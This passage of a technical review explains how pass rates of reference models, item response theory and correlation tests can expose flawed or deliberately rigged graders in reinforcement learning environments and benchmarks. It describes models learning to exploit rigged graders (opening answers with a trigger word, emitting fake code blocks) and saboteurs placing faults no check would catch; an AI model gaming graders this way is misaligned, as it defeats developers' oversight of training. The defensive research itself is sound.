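# Using the pass rates of reference models to detect flawed or rigged graders

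## Graders, pass-rate profiles and what each kind of fault does to them

In reinforcement learning, an AI model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make whatever earned a high score more likely. Developers of large language models use this method for tasks with checkable results, at first mathematics and programming and more recently office work such as filling in spreadsheets. If the scorer passes attempts that did not complete the task, or fails attempts that did, training favors the wrong behavior.

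One way to look for such faults before training begins is to have several models of known strength attempt each task and compare their pass rates. On most tasks a stronger model should pass more often than a weaker one. A task deserves a closer look if that order is reversed, or if every model passes far more often than the task's difficulty suggests. Researchers disagree about how to read this evidence. Some compare tasks through correlations, some fit a curve to each task, some want an outside measure of difficulty, and some would rather test the scoring program directly. The method's usefulness depends largely on how often pass rates look suspicious when the grader is sound, and on how many attempts a reliable warning takes. It is also unclear whether deliberate sabotage of the scoring would leave any trace in the pass rates.

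### Environments and graders

An environment is a task packaged with a grader and the files and tools a model needs to attempt it. The grader is the program, answer key or judge model that determines whether an attempt passes; much of the technical literature calls it a verifier. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI in early 2026, describe some typical environments. In one, the model edits the code of a software project that fails some of its tests, and the grader runs the tests again. In another, the model searches a copy of a holiday-rental website for the cheapest two-bedroom listing on given dates, and the grader checks the answer. In a third, the model makes a pivot table in a spreadsheet program, and the grader compares it with the task author's own version, called the reference solution.

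The same interviewees said such a task usually costs between $200 and $2,000 to build. Mechanize, an environment company, estimates that the computing for training on one task costs about $2,400, so a bad grader can waste more money than the task cost to build.

Graders make two kinds of mistake. A false accept passes an attempt that did not do the task, and a false reject fails an attempt that did. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of these mistakes and found that different types of grader tend to make different ones. Programs that compare a final answer with a key mostly make false rejects, because the same answer can be written in many forms. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the key. Test suites for code more often make false accepts, since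 a program can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests don't cover. Judge models also tend to make false accepts. On one set of mathematics problems, a judge model had a false-accept rate of 33.6% and a false-reject rate of 16.2%, while a rule-based checker had 10.4% false rejects and no false accepts.

These tendencies may not hold, depending on who built the grader. When language models wrote replacement tests for leaky coding tasks, 61.9% of the new test suites wrongly rejected the reference solution, so the repair replaced one kind of error with the other.

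### How a grader's errors reach the model

A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, has the model make a group of attempts at one task. The grader gives each attempt a 1 or a 0. The algorithm then computes an "advantage" for each attempt:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two attempts out of eight pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. GRPO makes the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely. The calculation uses only the grades, so if one of the two passes was a false accept, it receives the same +1.73 as the real solution, and the model learns from both equally. Gupta and Joshi observe that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts.

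The formula also explains why developers care about pass rates. When all attempts pass or all fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that a model passes at least 2–3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task at around 70%. An impossible task would still get through this filter if its grader wrongly accepted one attempt in twenty, because its pass rate would be 5%, even though every pass would be an error.

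The damage from grading errors depends on their pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates random errors from systematic ones. Random errors occur with one fixed probability for all correct attempts and another for all incorrect attempts, regardless of content. A systematic error depends on something in the question or the output, such as a format or a keyword, and a model can learn to trigger or avoid it. In the paper's experiments, moderate rates of random error mostly delayed training, while systematic false accepts that the models could exploit did more harm. When the researchers made a grader of decimal sums accept any answer close enough to the right one, its false-accept rate rose to nearly 1 by about the fiftieth training step. Almost every attempt then received full reward, and learning stalled.

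Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a developer cannot, in general, detect false accepts by monitoring the training run. They consider a complete record of training, which includes every prompt, response and grader verdict, and even the model's parameters. They compare a case in which all accepted responses are correct with one in which some are wrong. The grader issues the same verdicts in both cases, so the record has the same probability distribution in both, and no monitor that uses only the record can tell them apart. Their remedy is to audit some accepted responses for true correctness, which provides information that the record lacks.

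The result also applies to reference models, although Moya and colleagues do not discuss them. The pass rates of a panel, which is the set of reference models that a developer uses together, are also calculated entirely from the suspect grader's verdicts, so on their own they cannot expose an error either. A panel adds an assumption from outside the record, which is that the developer knows which models are stronger and that stronger models really do succeed more often. Any conclusion drawn from a strange pass rate depends on how sound that assumption is.

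### Flawed and rigged graders

A flawed grader makes its errors by accident. The best-documented cases come from benchmarks, which measure models rather than train them but use the same kind of grader. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks drawn from real repairs to open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of them, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. The reviewers found material faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the description never mentioned, and in 18.8% they checked for extra functionality that nobody had asked for.

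In one task, the model has to make a diagram tool read Python type hints. The original programmer's repair added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name. A model that fixes the problem correctly but gives its function a different name fails every time with an import error. The programmer who wrote the tests was checking one repair and had no reason to think about other people's.

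OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* found much the same in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks. An automated pipeline marked 200 of them as broken and human reviewers marked 249, which led the company to estimate that about 30% of the benchmark was unsound. Some of the faulty tests accepted incomplete fixes rather than rejecting correct ones. In 9.4% of the benchmark, reviewers said the main problem was that the tests covered too little of the requested feature. The automated pipeline put that figure at only 4.1%, so false accepts may be easier to overlook.

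A rigged grader, by contrast, is deliberately built to reward something other than the stated task. Egashira and colleagues created examples by altering a sound grader for arithmetic problems to pass any output that contained a chosen word, whether or not the answer was right. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open its answers with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but its accuracy levelled off too low. When the word was "python", the model learned to write a block of code-like text followed by an invented result. Gupta and Joshi quote its true accuracy as 0.6%, against 85.6% with the sound grader. The model did not learn to exploit a third version, which rewarded its trigger only half the time.

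A grader is flawed if its fault is accidental and rigged if its builder put the fault there on purpose. The two can be identical as programs. For example, a test suite may lack an important check because its author forgot it or deliberately left it out. Intention still matters for detection, because a saboteur can choose the condition under which the grader errs, and may choose one that no reference model is likely to trigger. Accidental faults are not placed to avoid detection, so finding many of them does not show that a method would also find deliberate ones.

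### The response matrix and item response theory

A developer runs every reference model in the panel on every task and records the grader's verdicts in a response matrix, a table with models as rows and tasks as columns. A model's pass rate on a task is the share of its attempts that the grader accepts. A task's pass-rate profile is its column of pass rates, with the models ordered from weakest to strongest. When weaker models pass a task more often than stronger ones, the task shows a difficulty inversion.

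Reducing repeated attempts to a single pass or fail removes detail from the matrix. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) used four sets of coding tasks, one of which included several attempts by each model. For their main analysis, they recorded a model's attempts at a task as 1 if at least half had passed and 0 otherwise. This is convenient for fitting, but pass rates of 5% and 45% both become 0.

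The idea of judging a question by who gets it right is much older than AI. Examiners have long checked whether the candidates who do well on the rest of a paper also do well on a given question, and have distrusted questions on which they do not. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) applies this classical check to 66 models and 567 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. For each question the paper correlates the models' scores on it with their total scores on all the others. One question reached 0.84, which means that good models got it right and poor models did not. Two others came out near zero or below, because some models that did well elsewhere did worse on them. A low value may mean that the question is ambiguous or has the wrong answer in its key. It may also mean that the question draws on a skill that the rest of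 the test hardly touches, and then nothing is wrong with it. (Correlation tests between tasks build on the same idea.)

Item response theory, or IRT, replaces the correlation with an explicit model of the chance of a pass. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, has one number for each test-taker and one for each question. Ge and colleagues use it with AI agents as the test-takers and coding tasks as the questions:

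P = σ(θ − b)

P is the probability of a pass, θ is the ability of the model and b is the difficulty of the task. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty passes half the time. With one more unit of ability it passes 73% of the time, and with two more it passes 88% of the time. Only the difference between θ and b matters, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary and the analyst has to choose it.

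In the Rasch model every task has a curve of the same shape, and the curve always rises. An inversion cannot be represented in it except as bad luck. The two-parameter form, which Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, trace to Birnbaum's work of 1968, adds a discrimination a:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

Discrimination, a, measures how sharply the chance of a pass rises with ability. When a is large, the curve is steep and separates models just above the difficulty from models just below it. If a is zero, all models have the same chance of passing, and if it is negative, the curve falls, so stronger models do worse.

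The four-parameter form, which Land and Bikel credit to Barton and Lord in 1981, adds a floor c and a ceiling d:

P = c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b))

Psychologists introduced the floor to account for guessing, because a candidate who knows nothing still has about a 25% chance of answering a four-option question correctly. The ceiling allowed for able candidates who slip. Land and Bikel apply the ceiling to benchmarks, where it is the probability that an arbitrarily strong model matches the answer key, and they treat a low ceiling as a sign that the key is wrong. The drawback of this added flexibility is that each task now has four numbers to estimate from one column of the matrix.

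### What constant errors do

How do a grader's mistakes show up in a profile? The derivation below is original rather than drawn from the literature, though its first step is standard. Let p be the true success rate, the chance that a model really does the task on one attempt. Let A be the false-accept rate, the share of unsuccessful attempts that the grader passes, and R the false-reject rate, the share of successful attempts that it fails. An attempt can pass because the model succeeded and the grader recognised it, which happens with probability p(1 − R), or because the model failed and the grader let it through, which happens with probability (1 − p)A. Adding the two gives

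observed pass rate = A + (1 − A − R)p

Gupta and Joshi give the same identity for the expected reward in training. For a panel, it means that if A and R are the same for every model, the observed gap between a strong and a weak model is the true gap multiplied by 1 − A − R. Constant errors of either kind therefore shrink the gap and flatten the profile. They invert it only if A + R exceeds 1, which means the grader passes wrong attempts more often than right ones.

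The table shows this for a weak model with a true success rate of 20% and a strong one with a true success rate of 80%. The errors in the last row are not constant.

| Grader | Error rates | Weak model passes | Strong model passes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | A = 0, R = 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | +0.60 |
| Lenient | A = 0.3, R = 0 | 0.44 | 0.86 | +0.42 |
| Strict | A = 0, R = 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.48 | +0.36 |
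| Reversed | A = 1, R = 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Strict mainly on the strong model | A = 0, R = 0.1 (weak) and 0.85 (strong) | 0.18 | 0.12 | −0.06 |

A grader that is only lenient raises pass rates without inverting them. The lift is A(1 − p), so it is largest for the models that fail most. Here the weak model gains 24 points and the strong one 6. A search for inversions will miss this fault, however many attempts the developer runs. If the developer reduces each model's attempts to a majority verdict, the lift disappears too, because the weak model fails and the strong model passes under both the sound and the lenient grader.

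A lenient grader is also hard to distinguish from an easy task. On the Rasch scale, true success rates of 0.2 and 0.8 put the two models 2.77 units of ability apart. If the grader were sound and the task easy enough for the weak model to pass 44% of the time, the strong model should pass about 93% of the time. Under the lenient grader it passes 86%. That seven-point difference is weak evidence of a faulty grader, and the two-parameter form can fit both observed pass rates exactly with a discrimination of about 0.74. To tell the two explanations apart, a developer needs more models or an independent estimate of the task's difficulty.

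A strict grader has the opposite effect on the profile. It subtracts Rp from the pass rate, which in the example lowers the strong model's rate by 32 points and the weak model's by 8. The profile stays low where it should rise, and the task looks harder than it is.

A simple mistake in the answer key can reverse a grader. Suppose a two-option question has the wrong option marked as correct. Every right answer fails and every wrong answer passes, so A and R are both 1. With four options and wrong answers spread evenly over the other three, R is still 1 but A falls to one third. The weak model then passes about 27% of the time and the strong one about 7%, so the profile is still inverted. If the question instead asks for a number, and the key has a wrong one that hardly any model would produce, A is close to zero and both models almost always fail. The same error inverts the profile on multiple-choice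 questions but only flattens it on open-ended ones, so results on multiple-choice tests may overstate how well the method works in environments where models write code or operate software.

In item response theory, if the true success rate p follows the two-parameter curve, constant grading errors make the observed pass rate follow the four-parameter curve, with a floor of A and a ceiling of 1 − R. A lenient grader raises the floor and a strict one lowers the ceiling. The ceiling falls below the floor exactly when A + R is greater than 1, which is also the condition that inverts the profile.

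The same threshold applies to training. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed GRPO under random errors in *Rate or Fate?* and found that the sign of 1 − A − R determines the direction of learning. When it is positive, errors slow learning, but correct solutions still become more common. When it is zero, training has no systematic effect, and when it is negative, wrong solutions take over. They found the same boundary in experiments where they corrupted the rewards of a small model learning to write Python. If constant errors have inverted a task's profile, training on that task would therefore make a model worse, so such tasks are well worth catching. For most faulty graders the value is positive, so the profile still rises and training still works, though imperfectly.

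### Errors that vary with ability

Any other grader can invert a profile only if its errors fall unequally on weak and strong models. The last row of the table gives a hypothetical example, in which the tests fit the obvious solution and reject valid but unusual ones. The weak model succeeds only in the obvious way, while the strong model usually finds a better design that the tests' author did not foresee. The grader therefore fails 10% of the weak model's correct solutions and 85% of the strong model's, which leaves the weak model with a pass rate of 18% and the strong model with 12%.

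A grader must be very lopsided to make a weak model outscore a much stronger one. With no false accepts, such an inversion requires the share of the strong model's successes that the grader recognises, divided by the same share for the weak model, to be smaller than the weak model's true success rate divided by the strong model's. Suppose the true rates are 0.2 and 0.8, and the grader rejects a tenth of the weak model's correct work. It must then reject more than 77.5% of the strong model's correct work to invert the ranking. If the weak model's true rate is 0.7 instead of 0.2, rejecting just over 21% is enough. Inversions between models of similar strength can therefore result from modest faults or chance, while an inversion between models far apart is rarer and much stronger evidence of a faulty grader.

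In principle, false accepts can also make the weak model pass more often than the strong one. In the original example, the strong model passes at least 80% of the time if the grader never rejects good work. To put the weak model ahead, the grader would have to accept more than three quarters of the weak model's failures, and more still if it also accepted some of the strong model's. A judge that approves empty answers might do this if only the weak model gave empty answers.

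In measurements, graders tend to accept a larger share of wrong answers when stronger models wrote them. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found this in *Variation in Verification*, where 15 language models judged one another's answers without an answer key. On mathematics problems, one judge, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 68% of the wrong answers from the small Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues explain that weak models contradict themselves and make surface slips, whereas a strong model carries an early mistake through a consistent argument. The judges were also slightly more likely to recognize correct answers from strong models. Put into the identity, with true success rates of 0.2 and 0.8 and no false rejects, those catch rates would give observed pass rates of about 0.46 and 0.97, so the profile would look healthy even though the grader is badly wrong.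 Judges with an answer key may behave differently, but there is little reason to expect false accepts from judges without one, a common kind of grader, to cause inversions.

That leaves false rejects as the likelier source, though there is less evidence about them. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified shows that tests often reject valid solutions, but it counts faulty tasks and does not break down rejections by model strength. The 85% in the example is only an illustration. The audit does show that false-reject rates differ between models for a reason that has little to do with skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the description did not, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that a particular release of the Django web framework had introduced it. A model trained on the original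 fix can reproduce the arbitrary details that the tests require. If that model is the strongest in the panel, the profile rises and does not reveal the faulty tests, but if it is one of the weaker ones, the same tests may produce an inversion.

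## The case for correlation tests between tasks

An unusual pattern of passes and failures on a task is hard to interpret when the panel has only two models. With dozens of models and hundreds of tasks, a developer can check whether results on that task correlate with results on the others, as examiners do with exam questions. The check needs only the response matrix, so the developer doesn't have to read the task, run a reference solution or estimate difficulty separately.

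*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) makes the most complete argument for correlation tests between tasks. Researchers commonly report a model's average score on a benchmark as the measure of its ability. The paper shows that using the average this way implies that no two questions in the benchmark should correlate negatively, so a question that correlates negatively with the others is suspect.

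### From the total score to non-negative correlations

The argument assumes that the total score is a sufficient statistic for ability, meaning that once you know how many tasks a model passed, knowing which ones it passed gives no further information about its ability. It also assumes local independence, meaning that among models of equal ability, passing one task does not change the chance of passing another.

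Now take two tasks, j and k, and imagine two records of results that differ in only one respect. One record has a pass on j and a failure on k, and the other has a failure on j and a pass on k. The totals are equal, so the two records must carry the same information about ability. That is possible only if the ratio of their probabilities is the same for every model, weak or strong. Under local independence the results on all other tasks cancel out of this ratio, which leaves

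odds of passing j / odds of passing k

where the odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). A model's odds on j must therefore be a fixed multiple of its odds on k, whatever its ability. In logarithms, the log-odds of passing any task equal one common function of ability minus a constant that belongs to the task. That is the Rasch model, with the common function as θ and the constant as b. Truong and colleagues take this theorem from a 1995 book on Rasch models.

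For example, suppose two tasks have difficulties of 0 and 1. For a model with ability 0, the odds of passing are 1 on the easier task and 0.37 on the harder one. For a model with ability 2, they are 7.39 and 2.72. The ratio of the easier task's odds to the harder task's is 2.72 for both models.

Under the Rasch model, a reference model's probability of passing any task rises with its ability, and its results on two tasks are independent once ability is fixed. The covariance between passes on the two tasks across the panel therefore equals the covariance between their two probability curves. That covariance cannot be negative, because both curves rise with ability.

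This last step works for any rising curves, steep or shallow, so the test still applies even though real tasks differ in discrimination and therefore do not fit the Rasch model exactly. The test requires that one ability drives success on all the tasks and that more of this ability never lowers the chance of success.

A clearly negative correlation means that one of these conditions fails. If most tasks correlate positively with one another and a single task correlates negatively with nearly all of them, that task is the obvious one to suspect. But Truong and colleagues show that sound tasks can also correlate negatively when the set draws on several abilities. How close language models come to having a single ability has to be measured. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) compared models' scores on the subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult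 reasoning problems, and found an average rank correlation of 0.64. After controlling for model size, the average fell to 0.48 and the correlations for a few pairs became slightly negative. These results indicate a fairly strong common factor, but they come from whole subtasks, which are less noisy than single questions.

The test also requires most of the tasks to be sound. In an early draft of their paper, Truong and colleagues simulated 100 models answering 200 questions, about half of which had negative discrimination. The correlation measures did no better than chance at finding those questions. This makes sense because the negative questions correlate positively with one another, and a total score to which both halves contribute equally no longer tracks ability. A developer who buys a batch of environments from one supplier could have a similar problem. If most of the graders rewarded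 long answers, for example, the total score would partly measure length, and the test might flag the few sound tasks as flawed. One way around this is to correlate each new task with the models' scores on a separate set of tasks that the developer already trusts.

### Three statistics

Truong and colleagues compute three scores for each task, and in all three a low value is suspicious.

The mean tetrachoric correlation scores a task by averaging its tetrachoric correlations with all the other tasks. Suppose each model has a hidden level of skill on each task, which follows a normal distribution across models, and passes when that level exceeds a threshold. The tetrachoric correlation is the correlation between the hidden levels on two tasks that would produce the observed counts of passes and failures. For example, suppose 10 of 80 models pass both tasks, 10 fail both, 30 pass only the first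 and 30 pass only the second. The ordinary correlation between the two columns of ones and zeros, known as phi, is −0.5. The tetrachoric correlation is −0.71, because reducing skill to pass or fail hides part of the relationship.

The item scalability Z adds up the task's covariances with the others and divides by the amount of variation that chance alone would produce:

Z = √(M − 1) × Σ Cov(j, k) / √(Σ Var(j) Var(k))

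Here M is the number of models, j is the task being tested, and both sums run over every other task k. If the pair in the example were the whole set, Z would be √79 × (−0.5), or about −4.4. Truong and colleagues treat any task with a negative Z as potentially invalid.

The item-total correlation is the ordinary correlation between the models' results on a task and their total scores. It is the easiest of the three to calculate by hand. Suppose six models score 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on the other tasks, and only the three weakest pass this task. The average score on the other tasks is 3.5, and the average result on this task is 0.5.

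| Model | Rest score | Result on the task | Rest score minus 3.5 | Result minus 0.5 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −2.5 | +0.5 | −1.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −1.5 | +0.5 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | +1.5 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | +2.5 | −0.5 | −1.25 |

The products add up to −4.5. The squared deviations add up to 17.5 for the rest scores and 1.5 for the results. The correlation is −4.5 / √(17.5 × 1.5), which is about −0.88.

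This calculation uses the rest score, which is the total without the task itself. Truong and colleagues include the task, which slightly inflates every correlation because a task correlates perfectly with itself. In the example, the totals become 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6, and the correlation rises to −0.77. The difference is negligible with hundreds of tasks, but the rest score is safer for a small set.

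The example also shows a weakness that Truong and colleagues list among the known criticisms of this statistic. When the share of models that pass is far from one half, the correlation cannot reach its usual extremes. If only the weakest of the six models passed, the order would be as wrong as it could be with one pass, yet the correlation would be only −0.65. If all six passed, the column would not vary and the correlation would be undefined. The test therefore misses a grader that accepts everything, although a task that every model passes is one of the things developers most want to find. Uniform results are not rare. Land and Bikel had to set aside 1,685 of their 20,986 questions because every generative model in their panel gave the same answer.

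### How grading errors change the correlations

Constant grading errors multiply both a task's covariance with every other task and the gaps between models by 1 − A − R.

Suppose a large panel is half weak models and half strong models, with true success rates of 20% and 80% as in the earlier example. If each model makes one attempt at each task, two sound tasks of this type have a phi correlation of 0.36. Replacing one task's grader with the lenient grader from the same example lowers the correlation to 0.26, and using the strict grader instead lowers it to 0.24. The correlation is −0.05 with the grader that is strict mainly on the strong model, and −0.36 with the reversed grader.

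A search for inversions would find only the last two of these four faults. A correlation test can in principle find all of them, because it ranks tasks by how suspicious they are and does not require a negative correlation. In practice, a drop from 0.36 to 0.26 is easy to confuse with ordinary variation between sound tasks, so a lenient grader may rank in the middle.

### What reviewers found in the suspicious questions

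Truong and colleagues tested the method on nine benchmarks, using results from HELM, a public leaderboard that Stanford University runs. The benchmarks covered grade-school and high-school mathematics, medicine, general science, several academic subjects, Thai school and investment exams, and AI safety. Each had between 252 and 5,693 questions, answered by between 40 and 91 models. For each benchmark, the researchers ranked the questions by mean tetrachoric correlation and gave the 50 most suspicious to reviewers. Two licensed medical professionals checked the medical questions, a native speaker checked the Thai ones, and one of the safety benchmark's creators checked the safety questions.

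The reviewers confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 flagged questions (84%) on the benchmark where the method worked best, out of nine benchmarks. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), a news article about the work, incorrectly gives 84% as the result for all nine together.

Some of the confirmed faults show how a question can favor weaker models. One question in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, concerns a car bought for $20,000 that loses value at "a constant rate of 21% per year" for three years. The answer key subtracts 21% of the original price each year and gives $7,400. A model that subtracts 21% of the remaining value each year, as one normally would, gets $9,860.78 and fails.

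One question in the safety benchmark AIR-Bench asks, in heavy slang, for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird" who is a technology entrepreneur. The question is supposed to test whether a model will write a negative stereotype of a woman. Truong and colleagues report that models that took "bird" literally and wrote about birds scored better than models that understood the slang.

A precision of 84% should be compared with the share of faulty questions a reviewer would find by picking at random, and for GSM8K there are two very different estimates of that share. An earlier team of reviewers marked 88 of 997 questions (about 9%) as invalid, but they looked only for ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys, not for faults in the grading program. Truong and colleagues also examined the first 100 questions of GSM8K, which they had not selected for suspicion, and found about 30% invalid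 when they included grading faults. Of those, 93.3% had grading faults, 3.3% were ambiguous and 3.3% had a wrong key. At that rate, a reviewer who picked 50 questions at random would find about 15 faulty ones. A precision of 84% would mean finding 42, which is nearly three times as many, whereas the lower estimate would make the improvement look almost tenfold.

The grading faults in GSM8K were mostly false rejects. The grading program took the last number in a model's response and required an exact match with the key. It failed "15.0" when the key had "15", and "3 PM" when the key had "15:00". In a problem about popsicles and ice cream, it accepted $7 and rejected $7.00, although the prices in the question had two decimal places. It could also take the wrong number when a model ended by restating part of the question.

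False rejects of this kind can make a question correlate negatively with the rest if the stronger models prefer the rejected format. Faults in GSM8K may have affected some models more than others, since DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, ranked third from the bottom on the original questions and second from the top after revision. Most models score close to the maximum on GSM8K, so a few bad questions can determine the ranking.

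Truong and colleagues used the 88 questions that the earlier team had marked to compare their three statistics with two simpler measures of how much the models' answers varied. All three did considerably better. Their rankings placed many faulty questions near the top and fewer further down, and each statistic missed some that another caught. When the researchers flagged a question only if all three statistics agreed, reviewers found more real faults at the start but fewer in total than when one statistic was enough. The expert who checked GSM8K using the rankings also found 16 invalid questions that the earlier team had missed.

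Checking for grading faults by hand is slow, so the researchers tried screening the questions with a language model first. They gave OpenAI's o1 each of the 100 GSM8K questions along with the answer key and several graded responses. It was right about 98% of the questions it labeled invalid.

### The signed isotonic R²

*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) starts from the same idea but drops the assumption that the relationship between two tasks has a particular shape. Hardy and Domingue also co-wrote the earlier paper. If one ability drives success on both tasks, a higher score on one should go with an equal or higher expected score on the other, but the relationship need not be a straight line.

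Their score takes four steps to compute:

1. For a pair of tasks, find the rising or falling function that best predicts the models' scores on one task from their scores on the other. The function may bend or jump, but it may not change direction. Statisticians call this isotonic regression.
2. Calculate R², the share of the variation in the second task's scores that this function explains.
3. Give the result a minus sign if models that do better on one task tend to do worse on the other.
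4. Repeat this for every other task and take the average. Tasks with the lowest averages go to the top of the review queue.

Without the sign, a question that good models reliably fail would look as healthy as one they reliably pass.

When results are only pass or fail, the method is simpler because any function with two input values is a straight line. The score is then phi squared, with its original sign restored, so the pair of tasks with a phi of −0.5 would get −0.25. Averaging these scores differs from averaging phi only in the squaring, which gives more weight to strong relationships. For example, a task with a phi of 0.3 with every other task has the same mean phi as a task with 0.6 for half of them and 0 for the rest. Their mean squared scores are 0.09 and 0.18, so the first task looks more suspicious. The flexible function becomes useful when scores have more than two values, as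 they do when a developer runs each model several times and records its pass rate.

Hardy and colleagues compare methods by their AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen faulty question as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one. Random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The table shows some of their results on three sets of questions from HELM.

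| Score used to rank the questions | High-school mathematics | GSM8K | Five MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed isotonic R² | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.861 |
| Mean phi | 0.889 | 0.872 | 0.865 |
| Mean tetrachoric correlation | 0.765 | 0.872 | 0.866 |
| Item scalability Z | 0.788 | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Correlation with the rest score | 0.789 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| Discrimination in the two-parameter model | 0.711 | 0.873 | 0.837 |
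| Difficulty in the two-parameter model | 0.670 | 0.746 | 0.761 |

The new score clearly beats the older ones only on high-school mathematics, where plain phi still comes close. On GSM8K, all the scores except difficulty perform almost the same. On the MMLU subjects, the simple correlation with the rest score does slightly better than the isotonic version. A developer with pass/fail data would lose little by using whichever of these is easiest to compute.

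Difficulty does worse than these correlation scores by a much larger margin. On high-school mathematics, ranking by difficulty puts a sound question ahead of a faulty one in 33% of pairs, compared with about 9% for the signed isotonic R². On the MMLU subjects, the figures are about 24% and 14%. Difficulty does better than chance because many faults make a question look harder than it is. But plenty of sound questions are also hard, and a low pass rate cannot distinguish them from faulty ones.

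This comparison does not rule out pass rates as evidence. The difficulty in the table comes from the same responses as everything else, so it is little more than a restatement of the pass rate. A developer who has an independent estimate of a task's difficulty can check whether the pass rate is too high or too low for that task. Hardy and colleagues did not test this approach.

Discrimination, the other parameter of the fitted curve, does about as well as the correlations on GSM8K, somewhat worse on the MMLU subjects and much worse on high-school mathematics. It uses much the same information as the correlations, since a model's fitted ability comes mostly from its results on the other tasks. The weaker results may be because a curve for every question is hard to estimate from fewer than a hundred models. In a repeat of the comparison on random samples of 50 models and 200 questions, the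 signed isotonic R² had the best average rank of more than a hundred statistics.

These figures probably make every correlation method in the table look better than it is. Hardy and colleagues took part of their list of faulty questions from the review by Truong and colleagues, whose experts had looked at the questions with the lowest tetrachoric correlations. Reviewers were less likely to see a faulty question with a normal correlation, and if nobody found the fault, the comparison counted the question as sound.

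Land and Bikel provide better evidence on this point. They had a language model check the answer keys in six of their seven benchmarks, not only for questions that a correlation test had picked out. When questions were ranked by correlation with the rest score, the model judged the answer key wrong for 98% of the first 100 and 88% of the first 200. This suggests that the method finds wrong answer keys, although the judge was a language model rather than a human expert. It is weaker evidence about faulty grading programs, because all of these questions were multiple choice or asked for a preference between given responses.

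### What a low correlation leaves open

Hardy and colleagues present their score as a way to decide which tasks to review first. The score does not show whether a task is faulty or what the fault is, so someone still has to open the task and look at the attempts. They recommend grouping tasks by skill and running the test separately within each group if the tasks cover very different skills.

In training environments, the person reviewing a flagged task needs to check more than the answer key. None of the nine benchmarks that Truong and colleagues reviewed involved a model editing a code project or operating a website. In such tasks, a low correlation could come from a fault in the tests or the task description, a broken tool, or a server that failed during some runs. The statistics require only a table of results, so they should still work for these tasks, but the 84% figure may not hold.

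A single number also hides the shape of the profile. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, object that correlation scores can flag a question without describing how it behaves across the range of model strength. With the six models from the worked example, a task that only the third and fourth pass has a correlation of exactly zero with the rest scores, and so does a task that only the first and sixth pass. In the first case, the strongest models may be finding valid solutions that the grader rejects. In the second, the weakest model may have found a loophole or been lucky. A developer has to look at the whole profile to tell these cases apart.

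## The case for fitting a curve to each task

A correlation near zero can mean that a task is very hard or that its grader is wrong. Fitting a curve to the pass-rate profile can in principle tell the two apart. On a hard task with a sound grader, most of the panel fails, but the pass rate climbs among the strongest models. When the grader has the wrong answer, the pass rate does not climb even among the strongest models, and it may fall. In the four-parameter form, the hard task gets a high difficulty b and a ceiling d close to 1, while the wrongly graded task gets a low ceiling.

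Land and Bikel found this pattern in real data. Most questions with a correct answer key had a fitted ceiling close to 1, whatever their difficulty, and questions with a wrong key formed a separate group with low ceilings. Their detector uses this difference to rank the questions.

### Fixing the ability scale

The panel had 114 models dating from 2023 to 2026, ranging from a small open model with 0.8 billion parameters to the strongest commercial systems. No two had pass/fail records that correlated at 0.8 or more. The panel included 108 generative models, which write text, and six reward models, which score responses and often serve as graders in training.

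The 20,986 questions came from seven benchmarks. Four test judgment by giving the model a prompt and two or four responses, from which it has to pick the one that the benchmark labels as best. The other three contain four-option questions in science and mathematics. The grader is always a fixed label, and a model passes if its choice matches it.

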